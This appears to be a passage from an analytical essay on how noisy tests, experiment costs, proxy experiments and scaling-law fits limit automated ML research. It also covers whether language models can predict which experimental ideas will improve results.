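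If scores and true quality are both normally distributed, a candidate that scores $x$ standard deviations above average has an expected true quality $r x$ standard deviations above average. The best score among $n$ candidates is $m_n$ standard deviations above average, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws. So the expected quality of the candidate the researcher adopts is

$$r \times m_n$$

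standard deviations above average. An imperfect test multiplies the gain from an exact test by $r$.

| Verifier accuracy | 10 candidates | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Testing 10,000 candidates with accuracy $r = 0.5$ gives the same expected gain as testing 23 without error, because the gain is proportional to $r$ while $m_n$ grows very slowly with $n$.

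With 100 candidates, raising the accuracy $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the gain from 1.25 to 1.50. To reach 1.50 with an accuracy of 0.5, $m_n$ has to be 3.01, which takes about 460 candidates, more than four times as many.

Improving the test's accuracy may also take less compute than testing more candidates. At $r$ = 0.5 the variance of the noise is three times the variance of true quality, and at $r$ = 0.6 it is about 1.8 times. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging 1.7 times as many runs per candidate is enough to raise $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6. This takes 1.7 times the original testing compute, compared with 4.6 times for testing more candidates. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that every run shares, such as a small model responding differently to a change than a large one would.

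In the normal model, a higher score is always a better sign, so the gains from testing more candidates have no ceiling. With other kinds of error, this can fail. Suppose a few candidates contain a bug that lets the model train on the test data. They will score far above the others, and the more candidates a researcher tests, the more likely one of them is to win. Iyengar shows that when a system submits its top-scoring candidate, its success rate approaches the share of good candidates at the very top of the score range as it tests more candidates. That share can be high or low. Weaver is a system that combines many weak verifiers to score answers. Picking its highest-scoring answer was right 86 to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. On GPQA, the same method was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

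Drug discovery may be an example of more testing with less accurate tests. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) try to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 despite huge advances in science and technology. Drugs were also more likely to fail in clinical development than in the 1970s.

The formula $r \times m_n$ shows how such a decline is possible. Screening 10,000 compounds instead of 100 raises $m_n$ from 2.51 to 3.85. If the faster screening method predicts results in patients less accurately, and $r$ falls from 0.6 to 0.39, the whole benefit disappears. A loss of accuracy that size would be easy to overlook. This calculation doesn't show that accuracy did fall, and many other things affect what a new drug costs. But a lab that replaces large training runs with a much larger number of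 small ones takes the same risk.

### The winner's curse

A noisy test also makes the winning idea look better, on average, than it is, because the highest score is usually due to luck as well as quality. This effect is called the *winner's curse*.

In the normal model, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate is $r^2$ times its measured advantage. In the earlier example, ideas save 0% of training compute on average, with a standard deviation of 2%. If a lab tests 100 of them with an accuracy of $r = 0.5$, the winner will appear to save about 10% but will really save about 2.5%.

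If the lab has to adopt one of the ideas, this doesn't change which it should choose. It matters when the lab can also keep its current recipe, because a positive measured gain may not justify adopting an idea. Hu and Tang show that if the average idea makes things worse by $|\mu|$ and the errors are independent, the lab should adopt an idea only if its measured gain exceeds $|\mu|$ times the ratio of noise variance to quality variance. If the average idea wastes 2% of compute and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is a measured saving of 6%. An idea that appears to save 5% would actually waste 0.25% on average.

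When a test is noisy, testing more candidates can make results worse. Suppose every proposed change reduces a system's accuracy by one point, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of two points. A single candidate has a 31% chance of looking like an improvement. With four candidates, the chance that at least one does is 77%, and with 20 it is almost certain. A system that tested 20 candidates each round and adopted the best-looking one would lose nearly one point per round while reporting a gain almost every time. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

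To see how large these effects are in practice, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The system scored all four on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. The researchers separately measured accuracy on 600 questions that the system never used for selection.

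Most rewrites after the first round did not improve on the version they were meant to replace, and the average one reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the setting. The test therefore had to keep harmful rewrites from being accepted.

Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered study, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. They ran each setup with eight random seeds on three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school mathematics problems. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the true accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 questions.

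Larger test sets did not always lead to better instructions. On question sorting, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256. On the mathematics problems, the gain was at most 3.1 points in any version of the experiment. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't help. Compared with keeping the version that scored best, a rule based on the threshold above ended 2.1 points lower and requiring the winner to pass a second test ended 1.6 points lower, though neither overall difference was statistically significant.

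One possible reason is that the system used the same questions in every round. An instruction that won partly through luck keeps its inflated score, which later versions have to beat. This works like a stricter threshold, although Hu and Tang did not measure the effect separately.

Two existing tools for improving instructions give a more direct comparison between accuracy and quantity. MIPROv2 starts with a nearly fixed set of proposals. On question sorting, it gained 11.4 points with 256 questions for selection and 5.8 points with 16, so the more accurate test roughly doubled the gain. The other tool, GEPA, keeps proposing new versions until it has used up a budget of scored answers. It could produce 91 versions with 16 questions per version, but only 9 with 256. The true gains were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. A less accurate test can therefore be a reasonable choice when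 it allows many more candidates, but the reported gain is then far from the true one. With 16 questions and a smaller budget, GEPA gained 38.8 points by its own scores, while the real gain was 19.2.

Scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. These results cover only instructions for fairly small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and training experiments may have less or more noise.

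### How large the bias is when candidates share a test

The winner's curse can be much smaller than a simple calculation suggests. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied their own automatic machine-learning tool, which tries many standard models on a dataset and keeps the best one. It seemed to beat two established competitors on most of 513 datasets, but Zhang and Zhao discovered that it had used the test data to choose its model and had often exceeded its time limit.

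The usual estimate of the resulting bias is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one model's accuracy and $K$ is the number of models tried. For about 40 models, this estimate averaged 1.30 percentage points. Zhang and Zhao measured the bias directly on 58 datasets. It grew as the tool tried more models but reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of the estimate.

The main reason is that every model was tested on the same examples. If the test set contains many easy examples, every model's score goes up and the ranking doesn't change. Only noise that differs between models can affect which one ranks first. A researcher comparing training ideas can therefore get a more accurate comparison, without extra compute, by using the same evaluation data for every candidate.

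Some of the gap has other causes. For 40 candidates, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is 2.72, while the exact value for independent noise is 2.16. The two figures also use slightly different baselines, as Zhang and Zhao point out. The estimate compares the winner with an average model, while the measurement compares it with a model chosen using separate data, which is already better than average.

A small average bias can still change a close comparison. Looking at the test data made no difference on two thirds of the datasets, but it added 3.25 points on one. Choosing by test score raised the tool's share of wins from 32.7% to 37.5% on the 104 datasets where the researchers could compare the two methods. Unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest of the tool's original lead.

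Hu and Tang's candidates were also tested on the same questions as each other, yet the inflation was 13 to 20 points. Test size explains much of the difference. The standard error with 16 examples is about 19 times as large as with 6,000, the typical test set size in Zhang and Zhao's classification tasks.

### Does a stricter test find better ideas?

The evidence so far suggests that improving the test should help more than adding candidates, but a preregistered study, *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), seems to show the opposite.

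Researchers had a language model propose rules for two practical problems, scheduling production orders in a factory and deciding how much computing work vehicles should send to roadside units. In each of 100 runs per problem, the model made 20 proposals, and a random generator made another 20 for comparison. The researchers filtered the same proposals in three ways. The weakest filter checked very little, the middle one checked all of the problem's constraints, and the strictest added a stress test. For each filter, they took the passing proposal with the best training score and measured it once on new data.

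Stricter filters did not increase the language model's advantage over random proposals. In scheduling, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In the vehicle problem, the advantage fell from 0.102 with the weakest filter to 0.062 with the strictest. But adding the random proposals to the model's own improved the scheduling result by a statistically significant 1.52 units. Chen and colleagues conclude that a more varied pool of proposals looks more promising than stricter verification.

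The experiment is a weak test of whether accuracy matters, mostly because the filters hardly differed in practice. The weakest and middle filters selected the same proposal in all 100 scheduling runs and in 99 of the 100 vehicle runs. To check that the filters differed at all, the researchers ran them on a separate collection of mostly random rules. In the vehicle problem, each step up in strictness rejected only 2 more of 310 rules. The difference was clearer in scheduling, but the three filters still rejected only 0%, 1.7% and 10.9% of the rules.

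The filters also affected only which proposals were eligible. The study always used the same training score to choose among them, so it didn't vary $r$, the accuracy of the ranking.

A stricter test is not necessarily more accurate. The stress test in the vehicle problem assumed the worst possible communication conditions and rejected some rules that would have worked well. In one run, it removed a proposal that would have scored 0.524 on new data, and the replacement scored 0. Of the 23 runs where the stress test changed the winner, it improved the result in only one. A stricter test raises the precision ceiling if it reduces $f$ by a larger factor than $\tau$, and this one may not have done so. When Chen and colleagues later tried busier conditions, where the constraints mattered more, the stress test improved the results.

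The generator was also very weak. It was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with about half a billion parameters. The best of 20 random proposals beat the best of its 20 in nearly half of the runs. Adding random proposals to its output is likely to help more than adding them to a strong model's output.

The benefit of the wider pool is uncertain too. Chen and colleagues found it in an analysis they had not preregistered. It appeared only in scheduling, and in the vehicle problem the combined pool did slightly worse, if anything. The combined pool also had 40 proposals instead of 20, so the gain could come from having more proposals rather than more varied ones. Doubling the number raises $m_n$ from 1.87 to 2.16 even if the extra proposals are of the same kind.

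Doubling the number of proposals was easy here because each test was a quick simulation on a laptop. If each test were a training run, the extra 20 proposals would double the compute used for experiments. Chen and colleagues have preregistered a follow-up that keeps the filter fixed and varies the mix of proposals.

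## What does it cost to test an idea in machine-learning research?

The budget example above assumed that a test takes 65 GPU-hours. That is about the average for the 2,653 experiments recorded in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which together took 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each experiment changes something in a fixed baseline recipe, such as the optimizer or the mixture of training data, and measures how much the result improves or worsens. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model can predict these results in advance, but their records also show how much compute such tests take.

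The experiments come from nine research settings. Six involve training a small language model from scratch (pretraining), two involve improving an existing model with further training, and one involves finding faster ways to run a finished model. Dividing each setting's hours by its number of experiments gives the average hours per experiment.

| Setting | What each experiment does | Experiments | GPU-hours each | Price at $3 an hour |
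|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference optimization | runs a finished model with new settings | 555 | 16 | $48 |
| OLMo3-100M | pretrains a model with 100 million parameters | 480 | 18 | $54 |
| Nanochat | pretrains 149 million parameters | 132 | 20 | $59 |
| Math distillation | trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems | 280 | 37 | $112 |
| OLMo3-190M | pretrains 190 million parameters | 132 | 42 | $127 |
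| Diffusion | pretrains 170 million parameters with a different kind of language model | 661 | 72 | $216 |
| Marin | pretrains 153 million parameters | 132 | 92 | $275 |
| Qwen3 | pretrains 153 million parameters | 132 | 117 | $351 |
| Code reinforcement learning | trains a 7-billion-parameter model to program by trial and error | 149 | 407 | $1,222 |
| All nine | | 2,653 | 65 | $194 |

The compute needed per experiment varies by a factor of 25 across settings. Model size explains only part of this. The Nanochat and Qwen3 models are almost the same size, but an experiment on Qwen3 takes six times as long because the recipes differ. Reinforcement learning on code accounts for 6% of the experiments but 35% of the GPU-hours.

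The 6,500 GPU-hours in the earlier example would be enough for about 406 inference experiments or 16 reinforcement-learning experiments. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed in both settings, the best of 406 is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77.

A researcher can also run out of time before running out of money. MLE-bench is a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, in which an AI agent has to train a model that predicts well on hidden data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent running one experiment at a time on one GPU produces about 1 to 20 candidates a day on the compute-heavy tasks. Each candidate therefore takes between 1.2 and 24 GPU-hours, and the 98 tests in the budget example would take such an agent between five days and more than three months. The AIRA2 system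 spreads the work over eight GPUs and runs about eight times as many experiments in the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the GPU-hours per test.

### Tests that consist of many runs

Some ideas can be judged only after many training runs. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets of simulated physics, from fluid flow to supernova explosions, on which researchers compare model designs. The standard procedure trains each new design on every dataset at five learning rates, with each run taking 12 hours on one H100 GPU. That is 80 runs, or 960 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the price at about $2,400.

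If the idea is a change to an automated researcher, the test is a benchmark made up of research tasks. The same article gives prices for one pass through several of these:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Compute | Price of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering tasks, up to 8 hours each | 56 to 336 H100-hours | $140 to $840 |
| ResearchGym | 5 research tasks, 3 attempts each | about 360 GPU-hours | $540 to $1,260 |
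| MLE-bench | 75 Kaggle competitions, 24 hours each | 1,800 hours on the cheaper A10 chip | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replicates 20 published papers | 240 A10-hours | about $9,500 |

The last two prices include tokens for OpenAI models from 2024, so a current model would cost a different amount. Even so, inference can account for most of the price of a test. On PaperBench, for example, the GPUs cost a few hundred dollars and the agent's tokens about $8,000. Testing twenty small changes to an automated researcher on this benchmark, once each, would cost about $190,000.

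### What the leading labs spend on experiments

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, they estimate 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, over twelve-month periods that ended in 2025. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and the share would be about 12% without the company's video models.

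Between 77% and 90% of the research compute budget went to something other than final runs. That share includes experiments, but also other work such as generating synthetic training data. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run, because experiments fail or need debugging, or because the next job isn't ready. The share of computation that went to research was therefore probably somewhat smaller.

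Budgets have grown a lot since then. Based on press reports of the company's projections, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its users. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Neither Anthropic's research figure nor OpenAI's total separates experiments from final runs.

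At OpenAI in 2024, the remainder was about $4.5 billion, which at $3 per GPU-hour would pay for more than 20 million experiments of 65 GPU-hours each. A lab with a budget that size can test small ideas on small models almost as often as it likes, and is likely limited mainly by how many larger experiments it can run.

### What multiplies the price

A single run often can't show whether an idea works, because many real improvements are smaller than the difference between two random seeds.

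Suppose the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the idea truly improves the score by $\delta$. A researcher runs the idea $n$ times and the baseline $n$ times and compares the two averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. By the usual convention in statistics, a useless idea should have only a 5% chance of producing a significant difference in either direction, and a real improvement should have an 80% chance. For that, $\delta$ must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

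$$n = 2 \times 2.8^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs for each arm of the comparison, the idea and the baseline.

If the improvement is as large as the noise, the new idea and the baseline each need 16 runs. If it is half as large, each needs $16 \times 2^2 = 64$ runs. At 65 GPU-hours a run, those 128 runs take 8,320 GPU-hours, which is more than the whole budget for the 98 single tests. A lab that compares many ideas with the same baseline can run the baseline many times and reuse the results, which halves the runs needed for each idea to about 32.

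Wang and colleagues measured the noise in their mathematics setting by training and evaluating the unchanged baseline 21 times. The standard deviation was 0.586 percentage points of accuracy. Detecting a gain of one point would take six or seven runs per arm, and detecting a gain of 0.3 points would take about 61. Those 61 runs per arm would use roughly 4,500 GPU-hours across both arms and cost about $13,600. For the pretraining settings, they reran each baseline only three times. With so few runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value, and the number of runs needed grows with its square.

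Even this much testing leaves some mistakes. Suppose 5% of ideas help by the amount the test can detect and the rest do nothing. The test accepts 80% of the good ideas. It also accepts 2.5% of the useless ones, because 5% of them show a significant effect and half of those look harmful. The precision ceiling from the previous section is then about 63%, so more than a third of the accepted ideas would have no effect. A researcher who only wants to pick the best of several ideas needs far fewer repeats than the rule gives, but then has much less reason to believe that the winner is better than the baseline.

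Tuning multiplies the compute again. On The Well, trying five learning rates instead of one raises the total from 192 GPU-hours to 960. Without tuning, a new idea may fail only because the learning rate doesn't suit it. The baseline needs the same tuning, as the AdamW recipe showed. One OLMo3-190M run takes about 42 GPU-hours, so trying five learning rates and then rerunning the best one twice takes seven runs, or about 300 GPU-hours. The lab can reuse a tuned baseline until it adopts an idea, but the improved recipe then becomes the new baseline and may need tuning again.

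Evaluating the trained model also takes compute. In the mathematics setting, the model attempts each of 60 competition problems 32 times per evaluation, using up to 38,912 tokens per attempt. One accuracy figure therefore requires 1,920 attempts and up to 75 million tokens. The Hugging Face article describes a more extreme case, the Pythia project, whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each of 16 models during training. Running a standard set of benchmarks on every snapshot can take more compute than training the models did.

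Researchers can cut the compute needed for benchmarks of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For benchmarks in which an agent works through long tasks, they can cut it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. For benchmarks that train a model as part of the test, the article reports no general method. The large reductions may be less useful for research than they look, because they come from ranking very different models, and a few easy and hard questions are enough to tell a weak model from a strong one. Two versions of the same training recipe may differ by half a point, which is too little for a short test to detect.

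Some qualities can't be measured automatically, so a person has to check them. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, each candidate database design took about four hours to benchmark. One agent-generated design was fast, scaled well, and passed its tests, but the researchers had to read its code to discover that it contained a data race, a fault in which simultaneous operations can interfere with each other. In an earlier attempt, they gave the agent $50 to build a data store, and it produced a fast one that silently lost updates.

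PaperBench replaces the human reviewer with a model that grades each replication against a detailed list of criteria, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. Grading costs about $66 per paper with a small model as judge and about $830 with a larger one. Human review is harder to scale up than either, because a reviewer who needs an hour per candidate gets through about 40 in a week, however many GPUs the lab has.

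### Four ways to make a test cheaper

Most ideas are too expensive to test at the scale of a leading model. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took 2.788 million GPU-hours (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*). That is 16 times as many as all 2,653 experiments in Wang's collection used. Labs therefore rely on *proxy experiments*, which are smaller, shorter or cheaper runs whose results stand in for the full test.

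The simplest proxy is a smaller model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data takes about a hundredth of the compute. Testing an idea on the smaller model gives the right answer if the idea helps small and large models equally.

Researchers can also test an idea with a shorter run of the same model. Training recipes usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so a short run differs from the first part of a long one. An idea that speeds up early progress may also lose its lead later, as Wen and colleagues saw with optimizers.

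A researcher can try to correct for this by extrapolating the learning curve. The researcher fits a curve to the loss from the first part of a run, estimates the final loss, and stops the run if the estimated loss is too high. Wang and colleagues cite work from 2017 that did this when searching for better network designs. The estimate fails if the run behaves differently after the measurements stop.

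The most informative proxy is a scaling-law fit, which uses a series of small runs instead of one. A researcher trains models of several sizes and fits a formula such as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $L(C)$ is the loss, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The researcher does this for the old recipe and the new one, and extends both curves to the scale of interest.

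The useful quantity is the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more compute the old recipe needs to reach the same loss. If the old recipe has constants $a$ and $\alpha$ and the new one $a'$ and $\alpha'$, setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

When the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale and one accurate small experiment can measure it. When the new recipe has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. For example, if $\alpha$ is four fifths of $\alpha'$, the gain grows as $C^{0.2}$. An idea that halves the compute needed at small scale would then cut it about eightfold at a thousand times that scale. A single small experiment can't distinguish these two cases, but a series of small experiments at different scales can.

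### Did the big advances need big experiments?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the history of language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and tuned the learning rate at each size. One version used modern components, and a "retro" version used older choices for four of them, such as the method for encoding word order.

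The versions with and without the newer components improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the gain from those components was about the same at every scale tested. Switching between two common optimizers, SGD and Adam, gave a similar result. A small experiment would therefore have measured most of these changes correctly. The gains were also small, mostly less than a factor of two each and less than a factor of ten in total.

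The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted curves to the amounts of compute in use in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

They also studied a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers fitted the Kaplan scaling laws and recommended using extra compute mostly for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow equally, which became known as Chinchilla scaling. The two recommendations perform about equally well within the range of the 2020 experiments, but Chinchilla scaling does better at larger scales. By 2023, it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor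 of about 3.7.

In this case, fits to small experiments were a poor guide to large models. Later researchers blamed the small size of the models and two choices by the 2020 team, which left some parameters out of its count and kept the warm-up at the start of training the same length for every run. More careful small experiments might have avoided part of the error.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM by 2023. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose gains grow with scale, make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, had already cautioned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit at much smaller scales.

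Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, argues that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the algorithmic advances that matter most. With Sanderson and colleagues, he divided advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit at large scale. Three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of about 3.5 times on a model with 165 million parameters. The compute-dependent ones, above all the transformer, can give 10 to 50 times or more, and he attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to them. If he is right, a company that could not run large experiments would miss these advances, and automated researchers could not speed up progress much on a fixed stock of chips.

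The same evidence also supports nearly the opposite conclusion, that a gain can grow with scale and still be visible in a small experiment. At the weakest level that Gundlach and colleagues report, the transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 in models far smaller than any in the table above, so nobody would have rejected the idea after that result.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate that training the base model in the original 2017 transformer paper took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A modern H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would do this in about three hours, which is less compute than the average experiment uses in any of Wang's nine settings. The larger transformer in that paper would take about 22 hours. Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments, and that the label refers to the scale at which the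 benefits appear in full.

Their experiments add little to the case for large compute. The only compute-dependent change they tested was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It did not improve the training loss of their small models, but its main purpose is to make a finished model cheaper to run, which they didn't measure. An engineer can calculate the memory saving from the design without a large training run.

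Josephson discusses an objection of this kind from Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs at the largest scale are now possible. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to a frontier training run, but far larger than what a lab could run a few years ago or an independent researcher can afford now. He thinks these middle-sized experiments are large enough to reveal compute-dependent ideas.

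Both sides accept that a lab can find a big advance well below full scale, but they disagree about how far below. Gundlach's result somewhat weakens the pessimistic reading, because it is itself an extrapolation from tiny experiments to models that take many thousands of times more compute. Anyone who relies on the 88% figure has to accept that scaling-law fits on small models can predict large ones reasonably well. OpenAI reported something similar in practice when it predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. But that forecast was for one fixed recipe, and it is harder to compare two recipes whose scaling curves lie close together.

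The transformer is also an unrepresentative example, because it is famous for its huge advantage, and huge advantages are the easiest to see in a small experiment. Most ideas that labs test today offer a few percent, so a small difference in how two recipes scale can reverse the result. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, mentions a study of data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training. Filtering helped at small amounts of compute, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, and eventually filtering made results worse. A lab that relied on small experiments would have adopted filtering and ended up with a worse large model.

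Proxy experiments can also mislead about combinations of changes. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured for each change separately and got 21.7, but when they made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9. Testing each training trick once and combining the winners, as described earlier, takes fewer runs than testing every combination. It would still find useful tricks, but it would overstate their combined gain, so the combined recipe needs its own test.

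Noise further reduces the compute saved by small experiments when an idea's advantage grows with scale. A proxy might take a tenth of the compute but show an improvement only a third as large, with the same noise. By the rule above, it needs nine times as many runs, so it saves only a tenth of the compute. Forethought notes that larger experiments make such ideas easier to notice, even when a researcher implements them badly. A lab looking for scale-dependent ideas may do better with a few middle-sized runs than with many tiny ones.

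Almost all of this evidence concerns pretraining. For reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning and programming, Forethought found no published curve relating the gain to compute. It thinks these methods probably also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and very small models rarely do. That would make small proxies unreliable for reinforcement learning, where Wang's experiments were by far the most expensive.

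## Can a language model tell which ideas will work before anyone runs them?

A lab can check an idea without running even a small experiment by asking a language model to predict the result, which uses only inference compute. Wang and colleagues paid about $6.30 to have Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, predict the results of 16 experiments, or about 40 cents each. A typical experiment in their collection costs about $127 to run, roughly 300 times as much.

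Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can save the compute for experiments whose results are uncertain. Some prediction error is unavoidable, because two correct implementations of the same idea can score differently, and so can two runs of the same code.

### Predicting the effect of a single change

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for eight Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. They started each competition from a working solution that ranked near the middle of the leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, then proposed changes to it, wrote the code and trained the result. One idea was to add a second model and average the two sets of predictions,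 which reduced the loss in that competition from 0.432 to 0.361.

The researchers gave five models the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact code change, and asked each to predict the new score. They divided each score change by the standard deviation of the score changes on the same task so that they could pool the tasks. After they removed failed runs, 269 ideas remained.

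| Model | R² | Correlation r | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% |

R² is the share of the variation in the actual changes that a straight-line fit to the predicted changes explains. It equals the square of the correlation $r$, so an R² of 0.49 means that $r$ is 0.70. In the normal model the gain from selection is proportional to $r$, so the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first has on average about 70% of the best idea's gain, however many ideas there are.

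Both gains are relative to the average idea, which may be worse than the current solution. Suppose the average idea is one standard deviation worse and there are ten ideas. The best one is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above average, an improvement of 0.54 over the current solution. The idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first is expected to be 1.08 above average, an improvement of only 0.08. A lab that adopted it without testing it would get about 14% of the available improvement.

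Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column based on whether the giver's name was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real gain was 2.75. On dog breeds, it predicted that a tenfold increase in one setting would lower the score by 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00. A lab starting on a new kind of task wouldn't know in advance how much to trust the predictions.

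Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea really gained two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any imperfect forecast shows this pattern, because extreme results are partly due to things the forecaster couldn't foresee. Someone choosing between ideas needs to know how much an idea really gains, on average, when the model predicts a gain of one standard deviation. That gain is R² divided by the slope of the fitted line, which is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, for Opus 5.5 and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other models. So the predicted changes are, on average, somewhat too large.

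### Do the deliberately bad ideas flatter the result?

In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would improve the score, and in the other half they asked for ideas that would worsen it. For the bad ideas, they ruled out sabotage and requested changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. This gave them a range of good and bad outcomes, but an automated researcher would normally choose only among ideas meant to help.

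Mixing ideas meant to help with ideas meant to hurt makes it easier to predict whether an idea will raise or lower the score. Ideas meant to help did so 88% of the time when Fable 5.1 proposed them, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. Ideas meant to hurt still improved the score in 15%, 15% and 27% of cases. The predicting models didn't see whether an idea was meant to help or hurt, but a model that did no more than work this out from the idea would get the direction right up to 74% of the time. Opus 5.5's 82% is 8 points above that, compared with 32 points above a coin toss.

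R² has a similar problem. Mixing good and bad ideas widens the range of outcomes, which raises the correlation even if the prediction errors stay the same size. If the ideas meant to help varied 70% as much as the whole set, the correlation for Opus 5.5 would fall from 0.70 to 0.57, and if they varied half as much, to 0.44. The published R² pools both halves of the set, so it doesn't show how large this effect is.

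Noise, by contrast, lowers the measured correlation, because the researchers ran each idea only once and part of each measured change was luck that no model could predict. If luck caused a tenth of the variation in those changes, the correlation between Opus 5.5's predictions and the true effects would be 0.74 instead of 0.70. Correcting for noise therefore raises the figure, but correcting for bad ideas probably lowers it by more, so 0.70 is likely too high for an agent that ranks its own serious proposals.

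Results depended little on which model implemented an idea. When Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 implemented the same ideas separately, 58 of 66 results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The models also didn't rate their own ideas more favourably than other models did, a bias that would matter when the same model proposes and judges ideas.

### What past experiments add

The models in that study had no results from earlier experiments on the task. Wang and colleagues tested how much such results help, using the 2,653 experiments described in the previous section. In five of their research settings, they held back some of the experiments and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each change would improve on the baseline. One version of the prompt included only the setting and the proposed change, and the other added the results of earlier experiments in the same setting.

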